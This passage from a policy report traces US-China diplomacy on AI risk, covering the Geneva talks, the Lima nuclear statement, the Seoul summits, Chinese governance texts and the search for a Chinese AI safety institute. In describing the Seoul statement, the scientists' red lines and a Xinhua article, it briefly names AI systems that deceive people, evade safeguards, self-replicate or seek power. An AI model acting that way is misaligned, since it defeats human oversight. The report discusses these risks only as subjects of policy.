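| International rules | Global consensus on the basis of safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A global framework and standards, with the UN as the "main channel" |
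| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" of China in AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open on AI risk and safety | Carry out what the presidents agreed on at Woodside |

Each government published only its own complaint. The Associated Press report *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) opens with the two complaints. The White House gave no examples of misuse, so the phrase could cover anything from surveillance to cyberattacks. China's complaint was easier to interpret, because the United States was restricting its access to the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, and Chinese officials had been protesting against the controls for some time. Translations of China's wording vary in harshness, from "repression" in the official English to "suppression" in *China Daily*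 and "pressure" in Geopolitechs.

The two sides' slogans for good AI also differ. Both include "safe", although the Chinese word is presumably the ambiguous *anquan*. Only China's version includes "fair", which the readout does not define. Chinese officials and scholars often use such language about who gets access to the technology and who writes the rules. An export control can therefore count as unfair, which would connect China's general principle to its specific complaint. The American version instead includes "trustworthy", which describes the AI system itself.

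At a bilateral meeting, the Chinese delegation argued that the UN should be the main forum for international AI governance. It also offered to coordinate with other countries, "including the U.S." The Americans also wanted a global consensus but did not name a forum for it.

Neither government's readout named a particular danger, such as loss of control or help with biological weapons. Neither mentioned testing models or sharing information about accidents, and neither announced a second meeting. Geopolitechs summed up the result as very limited consensus with no material outcome. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from the Singapore institute RSIS, was more favorable. It noted that the talks were between mid-level officials and had never aimed at substantive results, and it considered them an important precedent.

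### What China wanted

In June 2024 China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, published an analysis of why China favors the UN. According to the analysis, China wanted to keep American companies and the American government from having decisive influence over the rules, and to appeal to developing countries that have no leading AI companies. The United States had put most of its effort into the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China.

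Chinese scholars gave a similar explanation but thought the motive was good. *China and US take measures to raise awareness on AI governance* (Zhang, 2024), an article in the state newspaper *China Daily*, includes interviews with two of them. Su Xiaohui of the China Institute of International Studies said that China turns to the UN so that no country can use AI to pursue selfish interests or to "suppress, frustrate and encircle" others. Yang Mingjie, the president of another state think tank, said that China and the United States had a joint responsibility to study the risks in advance because both were leaders in AI. He also warned that countries with the best technology were using export controls as protectionist barriers. The American and Chinese analysts agree that China wanted a forum where the United States would have less control, but they disagree about whether the United States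 deserves less.

Most accounts of what happened at the talks appeared in 2026, when the governments were preparing new ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four attendees who said the Americans had arrived with high hopes. The Chinese dismissed their concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls.

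Center, who had led the State Department's delegation, gave a similar account in a WVIA radio interview, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He said the Americans had taken the presidents' mandate seriously, while the Chinese side had been professional and courteous but had "decided to play for geopolitical advantage".

The participants who have spoken under their own names are all American, and no Chinese participant seems to have published an account. The "high hopes" also fit poorly with what American officials told reporters beforehand, although the officials may have hoped for more than they said. Center was recalling Geneva while advising the next negotiators to manage expectations and verify anything China agreed to. Still, the accounts agree on the main point, and the Chinese readout confirms that export controls came up, although it does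 not show how much of the meeting they took up.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offered two reasons for the Chinese delegation's behavior. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought they found misalignment and loss of control rather abstract, because China was concentrating on using AI across its economy and was less focused than American companies on building artificial general intelligence, which could do any intellectual task a person can. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts the second reason. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and he is skeptical when China professes little interest in such systems or ignorance of their risks.

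Singer writes that in 2024 the United States rejected a "chips for safety" deal, in which it would have eased its controls on advanced AI chips in return for Chinese commitments on safety. If China was holding out for such a deal, its officials may have believed that the risks were real but declined to discuss them without getting something in return.

Each explanation suggests a different way to make progress. If officials found loss of control too abstract, test results or a serious accident might change their minds. If they suspected a trap, evidence from Chinese laboratories would help more than evidence from Americans. If China wanted chips, evidence alone would not be enough. The record does not establish which explanation is correct, and different members of the delegation may have had different reasons.

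Six months before Geneva, China had told the Bletchley summit that AI must stay under human control, which suggests that its leaders had at least some concern. They could accept that principle and still think the danger distant, which is close to how Sullivan described them. Later in the Los Angeles Times interview, he said he believed that Xi and Wang Yi were convinced, at a conceptual level, that the two countries had to cooperate, and had authorized the talks for that reason. In his view, though, they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

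The change of tone since Bletchley may have had more to do with the setting than with the MFA's leadership of the delegation, since MOST and the CAC were in Geneva too. At Bletchley, where MOST had spoken for China, Wu was reading a speech to an audience of many countries, without an American across the table asking for details.

### Why Biden's government held no second round

In June 2024 Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said that the United States was interested in continuing the AI dialogue, according to China-US Focus. Sullivan went to Beijing in late August for two days of meetings with Wang Yi. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) that the two had agreed on a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time".

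The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) was more cautious, mentioning "next steps" on AI safety and risk but no second round. Both documents mention a planned call between military commanders, so the White House was willing to announce some future contacts. Only China publicly committed to another meeting on AI, which is some evidence against the idea that it had no use for the channel. But a promise to meet "at an appropriate time" is easy to make, and China may have valued the talks as a place to protest against export controls.

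The second round never took place under Biden. Xiao Qian (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University, wrote in *Foreign Policy* that the two countries had held no formal dialogue on AI in the two years after May 2024. Neither government has published a reason, and no source records a decision to cancel the round.

The American election probably made a second meeting less likely. Biden had about eight months left in office after Geneva, with the election during that time, and China would have had little reason to make concessions to a government that might soon be gone. This is only an inference, however, and the two countries still had other contacts, including a meeting between their presidents in November. The Americans also had reason to hesitate, because the first meeting had been disappointing and they had no sign that a second would go differently.

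It is easier to explain why the talks did not resume in 2025. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that the team took a far more hands-off view of AI and did not seem particularly interested. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) likewise describes a new administration that prioritized innovation and wanted to keep regulation from hindering it.

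Asia Society argues instead that the channel did not survive the change of government mainly because it was run by diplomats and White House staff rather than by institutions with technical capacity and authority over advanced models. The State Department envoy's position disappeared along with the channel, but the American AI safety institute outlived the transition under a new name. This gives some support to the argument, since a working link between technical bodies might have lasted when the political appointees left. The new leadership would still have had to allow the contacts, however. Lack of interest at the top is enough to explain the break in 2025, while Asia Society's argument better explains why so little remained at lower levels. Neither explanation accounts for the months between May 2024 and the election.

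### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met for the last time during Biden's presidency, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies in Lima, Peru. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner" and consider its risks carefully. The official Chinese summary included the point about nuclear weapons, Dawn reported. China had not made such a statement before, according to The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

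The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is narrower than many descriptions of it. The Los Angeles Times, for example, later wrote of an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, the system of sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders direct their nuclear forces. The statement does not mention AI that watches for incoming missiles, analyzes intelligence or recommends targets, although such a system could strongly influence the person who decides. The White House readout also does not define "human control", and it includes no means of checking that either side complies and no plan for further work on the subject.

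Sullivan told reporters that neither country had been about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, and that human control over their use was "a good place to start", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The agreement was still the most the two countries achieved on AI in this period. Sandia National Laboratories called it the most significant advance in otherwise modest dealings, and Asia Society wrote in 2026 that it remained their only concrete understanding on AI.

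The day before the Geneva meeting, Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported that the United States was urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. A week after the meeting, RSIS proposed human control over nuclear weapons as a subject for future talks. Neither published account of the meeting mentions the subject.

How officials got from there to Lima is not well documented. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the two countries launched a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. He gives no details in that passage about its members or meetings, and the official readouts do not mention it. The agreement may have come through this group or through Sullivan's August meetings with Wang Yi. Either way, the two presidents reached it without a second meeting of the Geneva delegations. The White House gave the earlier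 talks some credit, describing the Lima statement as "building on" the AI dialogue and on the two countries' support for each other's AI resolutions at the UN.

The subject was also unusually easy for the Chinese system to handle. Nuclear weapons belong to the armed forces, which Xi commands as chairman of the Central Military Commission. None of the agencies listed at Geneva had to give anything up. MIIT did not have to press companies to comply, the CAC did not have to change a rule, and nobody had to judge the results of a model test. Of the four things a full counterpart must be able to do, Lima required only two, stating China's position and getting a decision from the top, and a meeting between presidents provides both. An agreement on testing commercial models would also require the other two, so Lima is poor evidence that China could deliver one.

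Xi's acceptance of the sentence on nuclear weapons in Lima shows that the dispute over chips need not block every agreement. He opened the meeting by criticizing the American policy of "small yard, high fences", a phrase for strict export controls on a limited set of technologies, while Biden's team was advising the next administration to keep the controls. The dispute, which had taken over the conversation in Geneva, was still unresolved.

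## How China described AI risk in multilateral and expert meetings in 2024

The Geneva and Lima meetings produced only a few paragraphs of official text, but China said much more about AI risk to larger groups of countries. In 2024 it sponsored a UN resolution on AI, issued a declaration at a conference in Shanghai, and sent delegations to two summits in Seoul, one on AI safety and one on military AI. It did not endorse the final text of either summit.

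### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Chinese officials took most of their language from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's program for building infrastructure abroad. The CAC promoted the initiative by publishing it in Chinese and English. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, CAC bureau director Gao Lin proposed in November that writers of technical standards use it as their guide and that China make it a key part of international exchanges. China's ambassador to the UN also sent the initiative to the Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

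The English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) asks research organizations to ensure that "AI always remains under human control" and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. It recommends testing AI according to its level of risk. It also covers misuse by terrorists, extremists and organized crime, and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs. It says countries, especially the major powers, should take a "prudent and responsible attitude" toward military uses of AI.

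Much of the rest is about access to AI. China said every country should have an equal right to develop and use it, whatever the country's size, strength or social system. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" (its usual term for sanctions and export controls) that disrupt the supply chain. It also wanted developing countries to have a larger say and the UN to discuss a new AI institution.

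The initiative states a principle on human control of AI but does not explain how AI might escape that control, set separate rules for the most powerful models, or specify what a developer should do if a test goes badly.

### The two Seoul summits

The AI Seoul Summit, the successor to Bletchley, took place on May 21 and 22, a week after the Geneva talks. The organizers invited China only to the ministers' meeting on the second day, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. It is unclear which agency represented China. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists China as a participant but names no ministry. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tencent and Concordia AI also took part, and Concordia AI published the remarks its chief executive, Brian Tse, made to the ministers.

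Twenty-seven countries and the European Union adopted the ministers' statement. China did not, although it had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months before. It was the only government on the British list of participants that did not adopt the statement. Eight countries that are not on the list also adopted it. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* nevertheless reported that China had engaged in the day's discussions on safety.

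The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is much more specific than the Chinese initiative about what could go wrong. It says "severe risks" could arise if a model helped people outside government obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The signatories planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

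China has not publicly explained why it stayed out of the Seoul statement. Two parts of the text look awkward for China. The text gives AI safety institutes a "unique role" in international cooperation, but China had no national institute. The statement's thresholds could also have led to limits on Chinese models. These are guesses from the wording, and the reason may have been more ordinary, such as too little time for agencies in Beijing to approve a text. China is unlikely to have objected to the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which appears throughout the statement, because in March it had co-sponsored an American UN resolution with those words in its title. It was also willing to sign texts on AI with Western governments. Earlier in May, Xi and President Macron had pledged to address current and future risks, according to Digital Watch's *China and France issued joint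 statement on AI governance*.

Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up, promised more than the Chinese government did. It was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit. The companies agreed to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their most advanced models, and the British technology secretary said they would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model.

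The second Seoul meeting, on September 9 and 10, was the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). This time the MFA clearly represented China. Ma Shengkun, deputy head of its Department of Arms Control, led the delegation, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). The MFA had used its regional department for Geneva, but it used arms control specialists for military AI. Ma called on the major powers to respect other countries' security concerns, avoid misperception and miscalculation, and prevent an arms race. He also recommended risk assessments, personnel training, and controls that vary with the level of risk.

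Sixty-one states supported the "Blueprint for Action" at the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul (*Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024*, South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). China was among about 30 countries that sent government representatives but did not support it. India and Israel also declined. DW reported that China had endorsed a more modest "call to action" at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in 2023. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that other participants had recognized China's principles, but gave no reason for staying out (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, 2024) tentatively attributes the decision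 to strategic reasons.

The REAIM Summit's *REAIM Blueprint for Action* (2024) calls for human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. China declined the Blueprint, but Xi accepted a statement in Lima two months later. "Informing" could cover warning and intelligence systems, which the Lima statement leaves out. If so, the Blueprint would have reached further into the armed forces, which may be why China declined it. But the Blueprint has twenty points, and China may have objected to another, such as the one acknowledging a political declaration on military AI that the United States had launched.

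### The UN resolution and the Shanghai Declaration

China had more influence over two texts from July. On July 1 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI capacity-building, which means helping developing countries get the skills, infrastructure and data they need to build and use AI. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, introduced it, so the MFA again spoke for China. More than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it.

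The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) reflects diplomatic bargaining, as it omits the initiative's objections to exclusive groups and coercive measures. It calls instead for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which an American diplomat could accept as a statement about fair trade and a Chinese diplomat could cite against export controls. China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) included the phrase in its opening sentence. The Assembly also expressed concern that actions contrary to international law could hinder AI development, but did not specify any such actions.

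China accepted a good deal of Western language in return. The resolution uses the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", refers repeatedly to human rights, and requires any technology transfer to be on "mutually agreed terms". It excludes military AI. It lists the "improper or malicious" design and use of AI as a risk but does not mention systems that evade their operators. The "central and coordinating role" it describes for the UN is in development cooperation, which is narrower than AI governance.

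China's resolution was about access to AI, so it is better evidence of what China was willing to trade than of which dangers worried its officials. The American resolution in March had also committed countries to narrowing the gap in access, the United Nations reported. Concordia AI's review of 2024, *AI Safety in China* (2025), reports that Fu called the two resolutions complementary and acknowledged the Americans' "positive role".

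On July 4, China issued the Shanghai Declaration at the World AI Conference, an annual event that it expanded that year to include a high-level meeting on governance. According to Concordia AI (2024), Premier Li Qiang opened the conference and Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary, announced the declaration. Ministers from more than 30 countries also held a round table at the conference. The declaration is worded as an agreement ("We agree to..."), but the published text has no list of signatories, so it is unclear whom it commits. *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024) described the declaration's purpose as extending and carrying out Xi's initiative.

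The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) is worded more mildly than the initiative, although it could presumably have repeated the initiative's complaints in full, since there were no American negotiators to satisfy. It calls on countries to "avoid technical barriers", distribute AI infrastructure fairly and refrain from discrimination. Its chapter on safety begins with data security and privacy, then turns to hacking, malicious software, disinformation, terrorism and organized crime. The declaration also calls for "human decision-making and supervision", which implies a concern about control, but it does not describe how people might lose control.

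### The texts compared

China wrote or sponsored three of the texts in this table, and stayed out of the two from Seoul.

| Text | Loss of control | Misuse | Unequal access to AI | Blocs and technology restrictions | Role of the UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Only as a principle: AI must stay under human control | Terrorism, crime, manipulation of opinion | A major theme | Opposes both openly | Home for talks on a new AI institution |
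| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 (China did not join) | Yes: deception, evading safeguards, self-replication | Chemical and biological weapons | A secondary theme | No objection | No special role |
| UN resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | No | In general terms | The main subject | Indirectly, through a "non-discriminatory business environment" | Coordinates development cooperation |
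| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | Only as a principle: human decisions and supervision | Hacking, disinformation, terrorism, crime | A major theme | Mildly: "avoid technical barriers" | "Main channel" |
| REAIM Blueprint, September 2024 (China did not endorse) | In part: malfunctions, and human control over force | Weapons of mass destruction, irresponsible users | A secondary theme | No objection | One of several forums |

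All five texts describe misuse as a risk and at least mention countries with less access to AI. They differ most on loss of control, which only the Seoul Ministerial Statement describes in any detail.

The wording of the Chinese texts also changed very little as different agencies took over. The Shanghai Declaration repeats, almost word for word, the initiative's list of terrorists, extremists and "transnational organized criminal groups", and its demand for AI that others can review, monitor and trace. Ma told the military summit that major powers should be "prudent and responsible", and the Lima statement uses the same two adjectives. The CAC's Gao had proposed using the initiative in this way. Although authority was divided, a foreign government would have heard much the same position from the MFA's arms control department, China's UN mission and the Shanghai authorities. Shared wording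 is of limited use, however, when the other side proposes something new, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

### Why the Chinese texts join safety to development

In a 2015 speech, Xi said that security (*anquan*) guarantees development and that development is the purpose of security. Qiao-Franco and van Beek explain that Chinese policy treats the two as dependent on each other. They describe its approach to AI as "prudent but accommodative", clearly prioritizing growth while treating safety measures as necessary to prevent misuse and protect social stability.

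The first half of this reasoning is familiar in other countries. Development needs safety because people will not use AI they cannot trust, and a serious accident could set an industry back. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang made a similar point in January 2025 when he compared safety measures to the brakes on a car.

The second half, that safety needs development, is more distinctive. Both the initiative and the Shanghai Declaration recommend using AI to prevent AI risks and call for countries to improve their technological capacity for governing AI. A country without computing power or trained engineers would find it hard to test the models it imports or to detect attacks that use AI. This reasoning also supports China's objection to technology restrictions: if a country needs advanced technology to protect itself, withholding that technology makes the country less safe.

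The argument also serves China's interests. Qiao-Franco and van Beek say one practical goal of its diplomacy is to escape "development constraints and international isolation." They trace the constraints to 2015, when the United States barred Intel and other companies from selling high-end chips to Chinese supercomputing laboratories. They date China's vocal support for equal benefits from AI to around 2019. The theme is older than ChatGPT and the wave of export controls that began in 2022, so China did not invent it to deflect the safety talks of 2023 and 2024.

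### Does the link dilute safety?

Americans who attended the Geneva meeting complained that discussion of dangerous AI had turned to export controls, and the Chinese texts show how easily this can happen. A government could do much of what the Shanghai Declaration asks on safety, such as protecting personal data and fighting disinformation, without testing advanced models for dangerous abilities. If safety includes fair access, a country can also present its trade demands as safety proposals and hold back on testing until it gets an answer on chips.

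Wider access may also increase some of the risks. The initiative calls for AI technologies to be publicly available under open-source terms but does not mention that terrorists could also download them. The UN resolution notes that open models have potential risks as well as benefits.

China replies that exclusion from AI is itself a harm. Fu told the General Assembly that most people, especially in developing countries, had not yet had real access to AI or benefited from it. China Daily reported that Premier Li included bridging the digital divide in the three suggestions he made in Shanghai. Chinese scholars cited by Qiao-Franco and van Beek say China has sought coordination but met with "stigmatisation" in the West, and many of them advise it to look for partners in the Global South. On this view, Western governments ask everyone to manage AI's risks while keeping much of the world from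 sharing in the technology.

China backed the argument with some programs. At the UN in September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced an action plan for capacity-building that covers research, exchanges, AI literacy and data. The plan also supports joint risk assessments and compatible international frameworks for them, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. MIIT took part through its think tank, CAICT, which runs an AI cooperation center that opened in July for the BRICS group of emerging economies. In December, China formed a "Group of Friends" for capacity-building at the UN, although Concordia AI found few public details of the group's plans.

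The reply is persuasive about the poorest countries, and the long list of co-sponsors shows that many governments shared the concern. It is less persuasive about China, whose leading laboratories cannot buy the best chips. That is a different problem from having no data centers, and describing both as exclusion obscures the difference. Even with equal access, somebody would still have to find out whether the most powerful models were dangerous.

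A country can also be specific about the dangers of AI while showing concern for developing countries. The Seoul ministers' document covers self-replicating models and biological weapons, and it has a section on sharing the benefits of AI and helping developing countries build and use it. China could have asked for stronger language on access and accepted the rest, but neither China nor the hosts reported that it made such a proposal in Seoul.

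### What the Party and the standards committee wrote at home

Two weeks after the Shanghai conference, the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, which meets about every five years to set domestic goals. Its decision called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". According to Concordia AI's review, the decision placed AI among matters of national security and public safety, together with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. The official English translation uses "safety", where some earlier documents used "security". The wording alone is weak evidence because *anquan* can mean either, but listing AI with biological threats and natural disasters suggests a concern that goes beyond censorship.

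A Party study guide to the decision emphasized that safety must not be sacrificed for development and urged officials to act early to prevent problems. This is firmer than the "equal emphasis on development and security" in Xi's initiative. The guide addressed Chinese officials, not the foreign governments restricting exports to China, so the Party could put safety first without weakening its case against export controls.

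The decision did not specify which dangers the oversight systems should cover or which agency should run them. In August the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, told Xinhua how he interpreted it. He wanted standards for safety testing and emergency response, but his examples of misuse were leaked personal information, fabricated information and intellectual property violations, all familiar concerns for an internet regulator. He also promised to strengthen China's own large models and computing power.

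In February 2024, TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, published a technical document on assessing generative AI. The document deals mainly with political content, discrimination and commercial violations, but also refers to "long-term risks" that include deception, self-replication and misuse for cyberattacks. On September 9, the day the military AI summit opened in Seoul, the committee issued its first AI Safety Governance Framework, which it presented as part of carrying out Xi's initiative.

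The framework separates risks inherent in the technology from risks that arise when people apply it. The inherent risks come from models and algorithms, data, and AI systems, while the application risks concern cyberspace, the real world, people's thinking and ethics. The framework covers misuse for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the possibility that AI becomes uncontrollable in the future. Concordia AI considered this a substantial treatment of the risks of the most advanced systems, and the first in a Chinese framework of this kind.

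It also found that most of the technical measures in the framework were not aimed at those risks. The committee called for research on making AI explainable, for tracking and sharing information about safety incidents, and for international cooperation on standards. These would help, but none of them tests whether a model can assist with a biological weapon. Still, the 2024 framework named the dangers, which China's diplomats had not done in any of their texts. The committee revised the framework a year later, in version 2.0.

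The difference probably reflects audience and purpose. Engineers use a technical framework as a checklist, so it has to be complete, while a diplomat seeking 140 co-sponsors has reason to leave out anything that most of them consider remote. TC260 also published its framework in English, so China was not hiding these concerns from foreigners. But a foreign official who read only the MFA's texts would have underestimated how much thought Chinese institutions had given to loss of control.

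### What Chinese scientists signed

Chinese scientists went much further in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series of meetings that began in autumn 2023. Its conveners include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, pioneers of modern AI who work in Canada, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Its Chinese conveners include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu.

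In Beijing in March 2024 the participants agreed on five red lines, things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without human approval
- seek power
- assist in developing weapons
- carry out cyberattacks
- deceive people

Three of the five, on self-replication, weapons and deception, closely match the severe risks listed in the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Prominent Chinese scientists had therefore accepted the substance of that list two months before their government declined to join the statement.

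The third meeting, in Venice from September 5 to 8, included people from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhipu AI. The participants wanted each country to have an authority able to detect and respond to catastrophic risks, and proposed three steps. National authorities would agree to coordinate in an emergency. Developers of the most advanced models would have to use tests and written safety cases to show their own country's authority that they were not crossing red lines. Governments, companies and donors would fund independent research on safety and on ways to verify what others are doing.

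Chinese officials had accepted the general idea behind the red lines. At Davos in January 2024, Premier Li called human control over AI a red line. But none of China's official texts that year specified what a model would have to do to cross it, placed the burden of proof on developers, or provided for checks by other countries. These were the main differences between the officials' position and that of the scientists, who had accepted all three.

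The Venice proposal for developers somewhat resembles existing Chinese practice. Before a company can offer a chatbot to the public in China, it must already test the model against a bank of questions, let the regulator check the results, and get approval from both provincial and national authorities. The questions follow TC260's February document, so they mostly reflect domestic concerns. China could in principle have added questions about weapons or deception, but the tests would still have applied only to models offered to the public.

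Agreement was also much easier for the scientists because no ministry had to carry out what they signed. They were not a representative sample of Chinese opinion. Concordia AI, which both promotes and reports on international cooperation on AI safety, focused its review on experts worried about advanced AI and acknowledged that others disagree. Yao's signature is good evidence that the argument had serious supporters in China, but much weaker evidence of what the government would accept.

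Some of the scientists' concerns reached official channels. On July 17, 2024, during the Third Plenum, Xinhua published an article on AI agents that might deceive people, subvert safety measures and escape control. The article drew partly on a paper by Yao, Bengio, Hinton and others. In September and December, CAICT published reports that discussed loss of control, and some also covered the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

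The dialogue met again in Shanghai in July 2025, alongside the World AI Conference. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, participants signed a statement calling for red lines and for research into AI that is safe by design rather than through controls added afterwards. At the conference, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself. What he told the Politburo about loss of control is not public. Hinton also met privately with Chinese officials.

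## China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, while Chinese scientists were signing statements on AI red lines in Beijing and Venice, other governments were linking their AI safety institutes in an international network. China had no such institute, though several Chinese bodies already tested models or wrote safety standards. The government had not chosen any of them to represent it.

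### Outside the network

The plan for an international network of AI safety institutes came out of the Seoul summit in May 2024. The US Commerce Department first convened the network in San Francisco that November, with ten founding members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Individual Chinese experts joined some meetings, but China was not a member, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). China therefore had no formal part in the network's research or joint model tests, and little say in what members would consider a good test.

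DigiChina lists three explanations that observers offered in private. The Chinese bureaucracy may have moved too slowly, the organizers may have wanted only "like-minded" partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. Sheehan's account mostly supports the first explanation, since Chinese agencies were still debating that autumn what to create. But an institute would not have guaranteed an invitation, so the second may also be true.

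### The search for Chinese counterparts

A month before the San Francisco meeting, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the Chinese bodies that foreign AI safety institutes (AISIs) could deal with in the meantime. It used the British and American institutes as its benchmark. Their three core functions were technical research (especially testing models), standards, and cooperation at home and abroad.

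To find Chinese bodies with similar functions, the researchers reviewed English-language work on Chinese AI governance, including Concordia AI's reports and Sheehan's articles. They also searched in Chinese on Google and on Sogou, a Chinese search engine, combining "AI safety" with words for testing, standards and diplomacy, and ran similar searches on Chinese government websites. To qualify, a body had to perform at least one of the functions and be part of the government or closely tied to it. If the function was only a sideline, the researchers required more than one sign of activity, such as several publications. These criteria excluded most companies and university groups, as well as agencies that fund safety research without doing any.

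The table gives their verdicts. The last column shows which bodies later joined the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

| Body | What it is | Elmgren and Guest's recommendation | In CnAISDA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under MIIT | Testing | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed laboratory | Technical research, testing and cooperation | Yes |
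| Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Laboratory funded by Beijing's city government and MOST | Cooperation | Yes |
| Institute for AI International Governance | Policy institute at Tsinghua University | Cooperation | Through the university |
| TC260 | Standards committee under the CAC | Standards | No |
| TC28/SC42 and CESA | Two other standards groups | Perhaps later | No |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Computing and research center | Less suitable because of its military links | No |
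| CAC | Internet regulator | Undesirable because of its role in censorship | No |
| AI safety bodies in Beijing and Shanghai | New bodies set up by the two cities | None yet | No |

The study found no ready-made institute. CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and BAAI each did some work under all three headings, but the best partner depended on the topic. The CAC was the hardest case. Elmgren and Guest thought its central role in censorship made it an undesirable partner, especially if exchanges would spread knowledge with both civilian and military uses. But they also thought the CAC would probably make the decision if China ever blocked a model over safety concerns.

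The Chinese tests also measured different things. FlagEval, BAAI's testing platform, checks whether a model produces content "harmful to the national image" and whether it helps with crimes or cyberattacks. CAICT's platform, Fangsheng, covers gender bias and violent content. It also checks a model's answers for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", which may indicate some concern about loss of control. SALAD-Bench, from the Shanghai laboratory, came closer to the work of the foreign institutes, with questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A foreign institute therefore learns little from a Chinese "safety" score unless it knows which test produced it.

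A search of public sources is more likely to find bodies that publish a lot. The Ministry of State Security, which reportedly helps test for cyber vulnerabilities, is not among the candidates.

### An association instead of an institute

At BAAI's annual conference in June 2024, several Chinese experts publicly welcomed the idea of a national AI safety institute after comments by Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who warns of extreme risks from AI. In July the Third Plenum called for systems to oversee AI safety, which some people took as a sign that China's top leaders were interested. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of what followed, based on dozens of interviews.

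Several groups seemed to be competing for the role. The governments of Beijing and Shanghai each set up a body with "AI safety" in its name, and people created websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June and later led the new Beijing institute. In a September speech at the United Nations, he showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to the foreign institutes. CnAISDA's Chinese name literally translates to the same phrase, so the plan for a network was probably circulating at least four months before the public heard of the association.

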